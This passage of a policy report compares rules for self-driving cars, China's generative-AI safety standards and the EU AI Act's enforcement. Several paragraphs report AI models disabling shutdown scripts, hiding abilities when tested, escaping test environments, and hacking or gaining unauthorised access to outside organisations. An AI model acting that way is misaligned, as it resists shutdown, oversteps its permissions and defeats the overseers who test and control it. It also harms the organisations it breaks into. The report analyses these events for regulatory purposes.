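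Cruise's taxi pulled over after a collision, which is normally sensible and which a test might have rewarded. But a careful driver who has just hit someone finds out where the person is before moving the car. The advantage of a broad standard over a list of manoeuvres is that it covers such situations without anyone having to anticipate them.

A one-off test also goes out of date. *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification* (2026) argues that static approval is ill suited to cars whose software keeps changing through over-the-air updates. The paper discusses the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards that do not explicitly address driverless ones. Under a process requirement, the manufacturer has to check each update and keep monitoring the car afterwards.

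Tests are still useful in such a system. A regulator can run surprise track tests to check whether the manufacturer is reporting its simulations honestly, much as repeat readings exposed false pollution audits in Gujarat.

### Is "careful and competent" too vague to certify?

British courts have used almost the same phrase for decades to decide whether someone drove carelessly or dangerously. But a court judges what one driver did in one situation, while a regulator has to predict how thousands of identical cars will behave in situations that haven't happened yet.

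Statistics alone can't show before release whether a self-driving fleet is safe enough. Britain has roughly one road death per 200 million vehicle miles. If a fleet drives a given distance without a death, we can be 95% confident that its true death rate is no higher than about three deaths over that distance. The fleet would therefore need to drive about 600 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse than average. That would take a thousand cars 12 years at 50,000 miles a year each, and a major software update might restart the count. The average also includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so matching a careful driver is a harder standard to meet.

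Another approach is to define the driver in numbers, as a 2020 UN regulation on automated lane-keeping does. Its model driver takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the force of gravity. At 45 mph, that driver would need about 56 metres to stop. The Uber car first detected the woman from about 107 metres away, so the model driver could have taken nearly three seconds to realise she was crossing and still have stopped in time.

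This makes part of the standard exact, and by that measure the Uber system clearly fails. But the model only gives how fast a careful driver reacts to a danger. It leaves out the most important number, which is when a careful driver would have recognised that a woman with a bicycle was a danger. The 2020 model was also built for cars cutting in on motorways, so someone would have to write new models for pedestrians, cyclists and junctions.

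The new UN regulation leaves this choice largely to manufacturers. Draft guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would have each manufacturer explain how it determined and applied the concept of a competent and careful driver. The manufacturer could compare its car with a reference driver, define how a careful driver behaves, or combine the two, and the draft does not treat any approach as better. Countries have adopted the standard before agreeing how to measure it, and the agenda for a meeting in The Hague on 7–11 December 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, still includes how to assess a competent and careful driver.

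Mutual recognition makes this more serious. If one country's authority accepts a weak definition, the car can be sold in the other countries without another check, so manufacturers have a reason to apply wherever the examiners are least demanding. China's delegate told the forum that China's national regulation would build on the UN draft with more detailed provisions. In its statement *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), the FIA, the international motoring federation, calls the rules a beginning and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

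The phrase works better as the claim that a safety case has to prove, since the objection is right that it can't work as a pass mark. The manufacturer would have to say what a careful driver would do, for example at a dark crossing, and show that its car does at least as well. Without this requirement, an auditor could confirm that the manufacturer had followed its procedures but would have no ground for refusing a car that drove badly. To stop manufacturers from choosing an easy comparison, the law should require the regulator to approve each definition of a careful driver before testing begins and to publish it, so that other countries and rival manufacturers can challenge it.

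The standard also depends on a comparison with human drivers. A similar comparison is possible for an AI system that does a recognised job, such as giving medical advice, where the FDA is already considering a comparison with clinicians. The standard is much less useful for a frontier model that can run thousands of hacking attempts at once, because no careful and competent person has ever been able to do that.

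## China's rules for generative AI: pass rates written into a standard

China has set numerical safety requirements for chatbots and other generative AI. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must be free of 31 listed risks, and a standard specifies how many questions the provider should ask the model. By contrast, countries adopted the "competent and careful" driver as a benchmark for self-driving cars before they had agreed how to measure it.

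### How a service gets its filing number

The binding text is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China. It sets no pass rates, but it requires providers to use lawful training data, prevent discrimination, protect privacy and keep out prohibited content, such as incitement to overthrow the socialist system.

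Article 17 adds two duties for providers of services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", a phrase broad enough to cover almost any popular chatbot. They must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms in a system run by the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator.

The Interim Measures don't explain what the assessment should contain. TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee, supplied the detail in February 2024 with *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), a technical document numbered TC260-003. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, describes it as the standard for the Article 17 assessment. A national standard with nearly the same title, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on 1 November 2025 (State Administration for Market Regulation, *Cybersecurity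 Technology*, 2025).

Before offering a new service, a provider that follows these documents will:

1. sample each source of training data and reject any source with more than 5% illegal or "unhealthy" content;
2. filter the remaining data and train the model with safety as one of the main measures of quality;
3. build a list of at least 10,000 banned keywords and several banks of test questions;
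4. test the data, the model's answers and its refusals against the pass marks;
5. write a report that gives a result and evidence for each provision;
6. submit the report with its filing.

The provider can do the assessment itself or hire an outside body. If it does its own, the 2024 document requires signatures from the company's legal representative and the managers responsible for the safety and legal parts.

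A company that builds an app on someone else's filed model only has to register the app with the local office of the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The 2024 document forbids providers from building on a third party's unfiled model. In a notice of 20 November, the CAC (2026) counted 1,245 filed services and 955 registered apps by the end of October. Apps must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number.

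The catalogue entry for *GB/T 45654-2025* (2025) lists the national standard as "Recommended", so it is formally voluntary. However, its introduction says that it supports filing and registration, so a provider that ignored it would probably struggle to file. Aviation has a similar arrangement, with a short binding rule and a detailed standard that the regulator accepts. The 2024 document also lets a provider use a different safety measure if the provider proves that it has the same effect.

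### One service that passes and one that fails

The main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions. It must include at least 50 on each of the 17 risks classed as violations of "socialist core values" or discrimination, and at least 20 on each of the other 14 risks, which include breaches of privacy, harm to people's health, and unreliable answers in fields such as medicine. The provider also needs at least 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. It should update the main bank and the refusal questions at least once a month.

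The pass marks in this table are the same in both documents. The two services are invented, and each has ten million items of training data.

| Test | Pass mark | Service A | Service B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People check 4,000 items of training data | At least 3,840 acceptable (96%) | 3,880 (97%) | 3,920 (98%) |
| Software checks 10% of the training data, here a million items | At least 980,000 acceptable (98%) | 985,000 (98.5%) | 991,000 (99.1%) |
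| People check answers to 1,000 questions | At least 900 acceptable (90%) | 930 (93%) | 970 (97%) |
| Software checks answers to 1,000 questions | At least 900 acceptable (90%) | 924 (92.4%) | 975 (97.5%) |
| 300 questions the model should refuse | At least 285 refused (95%) | 288 (96%) | 297 (99%) |
| 300 questions the model should answer | At most 15 refused (5%) | 12 (4%) | 24 (8%) |

Service A passes. Service B fails because it refuses 24 reasonable questions, even though it has cleaner data and gives fewer bad answers. Under the 2025 test method, one missed result makes the whole section on the model's output "non-compliant". Under the 2024 document, B's report would conclude that it "partially" meets the requirements, and B would have to explain how it will fix the problem. Neither document says whether the CAC must then reject the filing.

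The limit on needless refusals is worth copying, because without it a chatbot could pass by refusing nearly everything. Scoring also covers only the model's direct output, before any other processing, so a developer can't reach 90% by adding a filter that catches bad answers afterwards.

### What the pass rate misses

A small company can read these rules and know what to do, which is rarely true of a duty to manage risk "appropriately". An inspector can check compliance with most of them from records. The samples are also large enough that luck has little effect on the result. A model whose true rate of acceptable answers was 88% would have about a 3% chance of giving 900 or more acceptable answers out of 1,000.

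The greater weakness is that providers write their own test questions. The standard sets the questions' number, subjects and updates, but not how hard they must be. One company could score 93% on blunt requests that any model would refuse, and another could score 93% on elaborate attempts to trick the model, so the two scores aren't comparable.

A developer can also train its model on the test questions. The standard suggests that developers use a bank of "safety risk" questions to improve the model and then retest it. The bank for the scored test has a different name, but neither document requires developers to keep the scored questions out of training. A model can learn to handle 2,000 known questions and still fail when a user rephrases one. Monthly updates help, although the documents don't say how many questions the provider must replace. A better rule would have the regulator keep a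 secret bank and run part of the test itself, much as the colleges repeated pollution readings in Gujarat.

An average can also hide a complete failure on one risk. A provider may include as few as 20 questions about harm to people's physical or mental health among its 2,000. A sample of 1,000 would contain about ten of them, so a model that answered every one dangerously would lose only one percentage point. Each serious risk needs its own pass mark and enough questions to measure it.

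Even then, a pass rate of 90% or 95% is far too low for the worst risks. If a model refuses 95% of requests for help with a biological weapon and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of getting at least one answer. Pass rates suit common harms that each do limited damage, such as insulting or inaccurate answers.

In principle, a standards body can revise such numbers quickly. TC260 took about four months to turn its October 2023 draft into the 2024 document. The national standard took longer, from a draft in May 2024 to a final text in April 2025, and it kept the same pass marks even though models had improved in the meantime.

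### Political content

Many of the listed risks concern politics. The first group includes incitement to subvert state power, harm to the "national image" and separatism, alongside terrorism, violence and pornography. This group and the discrimination group account for at least 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard reserves for particular risks. The questions that a model should refuse only have to cover these two groups, so a provider could comply without including any about self-harm.

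The questions that a model should answer must cover subjects including China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot could fail by refusing to discuss politics at all, or fail the content test by discussing it freely.

A pass rate would work equally well with a list of risks limited to fraud, self-harm and other dangers. But whoever writes the list decides what a chatbot may say. A legislature that adopts pass rates should therefore put the list in the statute and leave only the test method to a standards body.

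### How the CAC enforces filing

There is little public evidence of how the filing process is enforced. The CAC publishes the services that complete it, but its November notice doesn't report how many filings were rejected or any penalties for operating without a filing. *China's CAC Moves to Active AI Enforcement in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports sanctions against the apps Jianying and Jimeng AI, but these were for breaking the rules on labelling AI content.

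The review may be stricter than the word "filing" suggests. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that officials test models themselves with batches of questions. An employee of one AI company told the newspaper that the company had failed its first review for reasons that were not very clear, and that the whole process took months. If that is typical, filing works much like a licence, and the officials' unpublished questions partly make up for the weakness of tests that companies write themselves. Those questions also make the published pass marks a less reliable guide to what the regulator wants.

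Providers must explain their training data and algorithms to CAC inspectors, and the CAC can order a provider to suspend its service for a serious violation of the Interim Measures. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that translated the standard, considers it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements are, given how fiercely Chinese companies compete and how quickly they update their models.

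The standard is especially weak on updates. It requires providers to have a mechanism for repeating the assessment in-house after "important" updates, but doesn't define "important". In September and October 2026, the CAC recorded changed filing details for only one service, which suggests that few updates lead to an amended filing.

China's regulation on AI companions, finalised in 2026, has clearer triggers for security assessments. According to the University of Cologne, a provider must carry one out at launch, after major technical changes, and when it reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly users. The user thresholds are easy to check, and they require a new assessment when a mistake would affect many more people.

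### Severe risks and loss of control

The 2024 document told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people or replicate or modify itself, and to watch for AI being used to write malware or make biological and chemical weapons. It included no tests for these risks, and the 2025 standard left the warnings out. AI Safety in China, a newsletter from the Beijing-based social enterprise Concordia AI, observed that the first national standards on AI security still focused on current harms instead of frontier risks.

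China has dealt with loss of control mainly in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which TC260 has revised every September since 2024 under the CAC's guidance. The first version said that future AI might acquire resources, replicate itself and compete with humans for control, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). The 2025 version added "preventing loss of control" as a principle. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) describes reported incidents in which models disabled the scripts meant to shut them down, hid their abilities when they detected a test, or broke out of isolation and into real outside systems to improve their scores.

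The framework doesn't bind developers. Carnegie Endowment (2025) said this of the second version, but added that it could preview future standards and possibly regulations. In an interview on the news site 华侨网 (2026), legal scholar Wen Yuheng said regulators can use the third version as a yardstick even though it isn't compulsory.

Other additions have been modest. China's revised Cybersecurity Law has a new clause on AI that creates no new binding duties, according to AI Safety in China. In May 2026, the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. The Straits Times reports that developers must improve their ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents. This duty doesn't specify a level of ability that an inspector could enforce.

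The binding rules would therefore miss some of the most worrying behaviour. In August 2026, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got past a test environment's controls at Britain's AI Security Institute. A model could do that and still score 100% on the standard's tests, which mostly check its answers to questions. The Interim Measures also exclude systems that a company hasn't offered to the public, so they wouldn't cover a model that escaped during development.

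Until recently, Chinese institutions did not treat loss of control as urgent. Before the escapes of 2026, AI Safety in China reported that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked it as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely in the near term. China now says it is speeding up research on broader AI legislation. AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026) summarises reports of planned safety standards but gives no timetable. AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* describes a 90-page report from a standards body that proposes eight new standards for agents.

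If those standards use pass rates, the rates will be informative only if models behave the same way in tests as in use. TC260's own framework warns that some models don't. This problem matters less when the tests are for insults or pornography.

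## The EU AI Act: detail left to standards bodies and a code of practice

China's pass marks fit into one standard because they cover only services that generate content for the public. The EU AI Act covers exam-marking software, border checks, lifts and frontier models, and its articles contain hardly any numbers about safety. The EU asked its standards bodies to supply the detail for high-risk systems, and had independent experts write a code of practice for the most capable general-purpose models. The experts took about nine months to write the code, while only one of the standards has legal effect after more than three years.

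### Sorting systems by use

The Act sorts most AI by its purpose. It bans a few uses, such as "social scoring" of citizens, and requires chatbots to make clear that they are machines. It sets no specific requirements for most other software, such as spam filters. The strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which the Act defines through two lists.

Annex I lists EU product laws, such as those on medical devices and lifts. An AI system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of these laws, or a safety component of such a product, and that law requires an outside check. Annex III lists sensitive uses in eight areas, which the law firm Arthur Cox gives as biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democracy.

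All the high-risk duties therefore apply when a language model is used in a hiring tool, but none apply when the same model summarises meeting notes. If a school starts marking exams with a general chatbot, it takes on the duties of a "provider", the Act's name for whoever develops a system and puts it on the market. This closes part of the gap that US device law leaves for general chatbots, but it places the duties on the school, which knows far less about the model than the company that trained it.

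A provider can decide that its Annex III system is not high-risk because it only does a narrow or preparatory task, such as sorting essays by subject. The provider must write down its reasons and register the system, but it doesn't need anyone's approval. The exception never covers systems that profile people. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, simplified this registration and narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that only assists users, improves performance or adds convenience.

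Cars and aircraft have their own safety laws, and the EU will write the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into those laws instead of applying most of the Act directly. A company that makes AI-assisted brakes will therefore deal with its existing vehicle regulator. The 2026 amendments extended this approach to machinery.

### The duties for high-risk systems

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system. The last column of this table applies them to an invented tool that marks essays in school-leaving exams.

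| Article | What the provider must do | The exam-marking tool |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9: risk management | Find the foreseeable risks, reduce them until the rest is "acceptable", and test against measures chosen beforehand | It may mark down pupils who write in a second language. |
| 10: data | Use data that are relevant, representative and as free of errors as possible, and look for bias | The training essays should come from every kind of school that will use the tool. |
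| 11: technical documentation | Describe the design, tests and limits in a file before sale, and keep it current | An inspector can find out who marked the training essays. |
| 12: records | Make the system log events automatically | If a pupil appeals, the school can trace which version gave the mark. |
| 13: instructions | Tell customers how accurate the system is and where it does badly | The manual gives the error rate for very short essays. |
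| 14: human oversight | Design the system so that a person can understand, overrule and stop it | A teacher can see why an essay lost marks and change the result. |
| 15: accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an "appropriate" level of each | A pupil can't get full marks by hiding an instruction to the AI in the essay. |

Article 9 also ranks the remedies. The provider must first remove or reduce a risk through design, as far as that is technically feasible. It then adds controls for what it can't remove, and gives customers information and training. So a provider can't rely on a warning in the manual about second-language writers if better training data would solve the problem.

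Article 14 mentions "automation bias", people's tendency to trust a machine too much, but it doesn't explicitly require evidence that people catch the machine's mistakes. A teacher with 30 seconds to check each essay an AI tool has graded is allowed to overrule the grade but will rarely do so. Adding EASA's test of whether the human role is realistic would improve Article 14.

Article 17 requires a quality management system covering 13 subjects, including design control, testing, data management, incident reports and the responsibilities of managers and staff. The article resembles the FDA's rules for medical devices, and a device maker can add the AI duties to the system it already has. Unlike the British law on self-driving vehicles, it doesn't require the company to nominate one person who can go to prison for false information.

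None of these articles sets a maximum error rate for the exam-marking tool or any other system. A small provider that reads them will know which topics to cover but will have very little idea when it has done enough.

### Checks before and after sale

The provider carries out a conformity assessment before sale. For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, it does this alone. It checks its quality management system against Article 17 and its technical file against the other requirements, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system in an EU database. The eighth area is biometrics, where an outside assessor, known as a notified body, has a role, but the provider can still assess itself if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Annex I products follow the procedure in their own product law, which often involves a notified body.

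A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after sale, changes that the provider planned and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications. This is close to the FDA's change control plan, except that the FDA has to approve an American maker's plan, while most European providers will approve their own.

After a system is sold, the provider must follow a monitoring plan and report serious incidents to the national authority. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to impose a template for the plan. Instead, the Commission must publish guidance and a voluntary template by 2 September 2027, three months before the first providers will need them.

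National authorities can order a provider to correct or withdraw a system, and they can also fine it. The maximum depends on the breach:

- for a prohibited practice, €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover;
- for breaking the high-risk duties, €15 million or 3%;
- for giving the authorities false or misleading information, €7.5 million or 1%.

The higher figure applies to large companies and the lower to small and medium-sized ones. A small firm with a turnover of €2 million could therefore pay at most €60,000 for breaking the high-risk duties. Oddly, a provider risks a smaller fine for concealing a breach than for the breach itself. The Cruise case suggests that a law should treat concealment at least as severely as the breach.

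### How harmonised standards are meant to work

The Commission asks two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write a standard. If it is satisfied with the result, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. From then on, the law presumes that a provider who follows the standard meets the requirements it covers. To overturn that presumption, an authority would have to show what is wrong. The Commission decides whether to cite a standard, which is the power Schuett and colleagues want regulators to keep.

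According to *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service last updated in October 2026, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC in May 2023 to develop harmonised standards by April 2025. They missed that deadline and an extended one of August 2025. By October 2026 they had finished one standard and were still developing the rest.

The finished standard is EN 18286, on quality management. CEN and CENELEC approved it in June 2026, and it took effect on 14 October, when the Commission cited it, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control and documentation in any sector, and links it especially to Article 17. It was probably the easiest to write, since engineers have had quality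 management standards for decades. It helps the maker of the exam-marking tool organise its work, but the maker still has no standard for how accurate or unbiased the tool must be.

Several things slowed the work. The Commission requested the standards a year before the EU agreed the final text of the Act, so the drafters began with requirements that could still change. They could not adopt the existing international standard on managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, as it stood, because it helps an organisation manage risks to its own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. National standards bodies with different interests also have to agree, and engineers had no established test for some subjects, such as risks to fundamental rights.

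In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC began allowing draft standards to go to publication without a second vote if national bodies approve them at the main consultation. This saves months but removes a chance to catch mistakes in texts that will have legal force for years.

### The deadlines after the 2026 amendments

Without standards, companies faced duties that nobody had spelled out, so the EU postponed them through the Digital Omnibus. Parliament voted for it on 16 June 2026 and the Council of member states on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and took effect three days later (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026), less than a week before most of the high-risk duties would have applied.

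| Date | What applies |
| --- | --- |
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the remaining Act, and the Commission's power to enforce the duties on general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that produces child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent |
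| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for the uses in Annex III (originally 2 August 2026) |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for the products in Annex I (originally 2 August 2027) |

The Commission wanted the high-risk duties to start once the standards were ready, with a final date after which they would apply regardless. Parliament and the Council chose fixed dates instead. Companies can plan around these, and late standards can't by themselves delay the law again. But if the standards are not ready by December 2027, providers will face the same problem as in 2026.

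The amendments also clarify that a provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the deadline can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A company that launches its exam-marking tool in November 2027 could sell it for years on those terms. This gives companies a reason to launch early. It may also discourage them from fixing a serious weakness, because a significant redesign would make all the duties apply at once.

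### Models with systemic risk

A general-purpose model has no single use to classify it by, so the Act sets separate duties for these models. It sets stricter duties for models with "systemic risk", meaning that their capabilities could cause large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations (ten trillion trillion), but the provider can contest this. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold.

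Article 55 then gives four duties. The provider must:

- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including attempts to provoke bad behaviour;
- assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release or use;
- record serious incidents and report them "without undue delay";
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against attack.

These duties are about as broad as the principles that Schuett and colleagues recommend for frontier AI. The detail is in the safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Independent experts drafted the code, with comments from about a thousand participants. Signing is voluntary, but a provider that doesn't sign has to show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

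### The Code, step by step

A company that signs the safety and security chapter commits to the following steps:

1. **Framework.** It writes a safety and security framework that explains how it will assess risks, which levels of risk it will accept and who is responsible. The framework must be ready at least two weeks before the model's release.
2. **Risk identification.** It always examines four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. It also searches for others and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
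3. **Risk analysis.** It tests the model, estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be, and gathers evidence from use. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company can't find anyone qualified.
4. **Acceptance.** It compares the results with its acceptance criteria and adds a safety margin. It may continue with development, release or use only if it finds the risks acceptable.
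5. **Safeguards.** If the risks are too high, it adds safeguards against misuse or bad behaviour and repeats the assessment. It must also protect the model from theft, including by its own staff.
6. **Model report.** It sends the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report on all this by the day of release. With the Office's agreement, it can send an interim version first and the full report up to 15 business days later.
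7. **Updates and incidents.** It updates the report when something undermines its conclusions, and normally at least every six months for its most capable models. It reports serious incidents within fixed deadlines.

The hardest decision comes in the acceptance step, and the Code leaves most of it to the company. For the four risks above, the company must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do, including at least one that the model has not yet reached.

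Suppose a company puts a model in its upper tier for cyberattacks if the model can break into five of ten simulated business networks without help. A new model breaks into three. The company uses a safety margin of two networks, in case better tools soon raise the score, so it treats the model as having reached the upper tier and adds the stricter safeguards. With a margin of one, the same model would be in the lower tier and the company could sell it without those safeguards. The company chose the networks, the threshold, the margin and the safeguards, and the Code only requires it to explain these choices.

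The model report must justify the decision to go ahead and describe the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. This closely resembles the scope clause in the safety case that Buhl and colleagues propose. But unlike an offshore operator, the company can go ahead as soon as it submits the report. If the AI Office finds the argument weak, it has to act against a model people are already using.

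Under the Code, companies must also assign responsibility for systemic risks at every level of the organisation, tell staff each year how to raise concerns, and not retaliate against anyone who takes a concern to the authorities. The public sees much less than the AI Office does, because companies have to publish only summaries, and only where these are needed to assess or reduce systemic risks. In California, New York and Illinois, by contrast, developers have to publish the safety rules they write for themselves.

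Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the code of practice. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta has not signed. Meta still has to comply with Article 55, but the AI Office has no agreed text to compare Meta's work with.

### Incident reports

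The deadlines for reporting incidents are nearly the same for high-risk systems as for companies that have signed the Code. Each deadline starts when the company learns of the incident and the AI's part in it.

| Incident | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
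| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days | 15 days |

Under the Code, a company must also update its report at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it. The Code counts cyberattacks and cases in which a model copies itself out of the company's systems as cybersecurity breaches. An escaped agent's attack on another company seems to qualify, although the agent's developer could dispute that the breach was "serious". The European wording looks better suited to such events than California's, since California decided that the Hugging Face hack did not meet its threshold.

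Article 73 covers only incidents that led to harm. If a hospital's AI recommends a fatal dose and a nurse notices in time, the provider doesn't have to report it. An AI law should require reports of at least the most serious near misses.

### What the AI Office has enforced

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties on general-purpose models. *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (European Commission) describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as the preferred first step. If those are not enough, the Commission can demand information or access to a model, order a provider to reduce risks, restrict or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the maximum fine is €15 million if that is higher than the 3%, and that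 the Commission can also fine a provider for refusing a request for information.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of models with systemic risk got extra questions on Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents such providers in the EU, found the Office "very cooperative" before August and thinks it now expects providers to be ready. The Office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

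The first serious test of the Act involves OpenAI and Anthropic. An OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesman as saying on 11 September that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Euronews account that both companies handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said the requests cover security, outside evaluation and how providers monitor the use of their models. The security questions include whether the models run in environments they can't break out of.

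By 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. Four months after getting its powers, the AI Office had asked questions that companies could not safely ignore, but it had published no finding on whether either company broke the law.

The Commission may also lose on a point of law. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin reports that lawyers argue it doesn't, because the Act exempts research. The exemption covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market.

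The Commission could make two replies based on the text. First, the exemption doesn't apply to testing "in real world conditions", and an agent that breaks into a company's live systems is operating outside the laboratory. But the drafters probably meant planned trials with real users. Second, Article 55 requires providers to assess risks from a model's development, which would make little sense if the law covered nothing before release. The second reply is stronger, but it remains unclear whether the law covers a model that its provider never puts on the market. The exemption would also matter less if the models had already been on sale when they escaped.

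Britain's law on self-driving vehicles and China's rules on generative AI also leave out systems that are still in development. A legislature that wants to cover escapes should write into the statute that the duty to contain a dangerous model begins with training.

The AI Office's size is another limit. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Digital Omnibus calls for enough permanent staff with deep technical expertise, but leaves funding to the EU's budget process. A team of 36 can examine a few models closely, but can't check every claim in all the major developers' model reports, which arrive on release day and need updating twice a year.

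### Standards and the Code compared

| | Harmonised standards | Code of Practice |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | 41 months from the request to the first standard with legal effect | About nine months of drafting, finished ten weeks after the legal deadline |
| Precision | Meant to be exact enough for an auditor, but the finished one covers how a company is run, not how accurate its AI must be | Exact about documents and deadlines, open about how much risk is acceptable |
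| Industry influence | Strong, because companies supply many of the experts who write the text | Weaker over the final wording, but model developers had their own workshops with the drafters |
| Legal effect | The law presumes compliance once the Commission cites the standard | No presumption, though signatories can use it to show compliance |

The Code was easier to write because it applies to perhaps a dozen companies with similar products, and its drafters could settle disputes without a vote of national bodies. The standards have to suit products as different as exam-marking tools and border controls. Even so, the difference in speed is large enough to suggest that a small group of independent experts is the better choice where the technology changes every few months.

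Industry influences both the standards and the code of practice. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that monitors lobbying, found in January 2025 that companies and consultancies supplied more than half of the members of the committee writing the AI standards. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* notes that ANEC, which represents consumers, also worked on the quality management standard from the start. But few consumer groups can pay an engineer to attend years of meetings, as a company can. The people who wrote the Code worked for neither the developers nor the Commission, which made it harder for a company to block a sentence it disliked.

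The Commission presents the Code as comparable to a harmonised standard, according to European Parliament Research, but only a standard gives a presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. The 2026 amendments removed the Commission's power to formally approve a code and give it general validity across the EU. Signing the Code still has some legal value, because the Commission must consider a company's commitments under it when setting a fine.

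The Code's weak legal effect also has an advantage, because the AI Office can accept that a company followed the Code and still find that it did too little. Once the Commission has cited a lenient standard, by contrast, an authority has to overcome the presumption of conformity in every case or get the citation withdrawn. For risks as poorly understood as loss of control, a regulator should keep the freedom that the Code allows, but for a small company with a hiring or exam-marking tool, the certainty of a standard matters more.

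Access to the text also matters most to small companies. Anyone can download the Code for free, while standards bodies usually sell their standards. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards form part of EU law and that there was an overriding public interest in access to four of them, on toy safety. Lawmakers elsewhere could avoid such a dispute by paying for a standard to be published free of charge when they request it.

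### Costs for small firms

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes are "more cosmetic than real" and only bought time. She is partly right, since the amendments left most of Articles 9 to 15 as they were. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027*, says the Commission estimated extra costs of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems.

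The quality management system can cost much more. A study for the Commission's 2021 impact assessment put the cost of a new one at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year for maintenance. A company with ten products can spread the initial cost across them, at €19,300 to €33,000 each, but a start-up with one product must pay it all for that product. The duty therefore favours large companies, even though it is the same for everyone.

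The EU's answer is a simpler way to comply with the quality management duty. The Act originally offered it only to firms with fewer than ten employees, and the amendments extended it to all small and medium-sized companies. This helps with the largest fixed cost, but a company's size is a poor guide to the harm it can do. A firm with 40 staff could supply an exam-marking tool to every school in a country. It would be better to base eligibility on the number of people the system affects, much as China's rules for AI companions use the number of users.

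### Companies that assess themselves

For most Annex III systems, the Act doesn't require anyone outside the provider to check its work before sale. A company selling an exam-marking tool, for example, decides for itself whether the tool's bias is acceptable. The Nimrod's safety case and the false pollution audits in Gujarat both show how easily a check fails when the people doing it want a particular answer.

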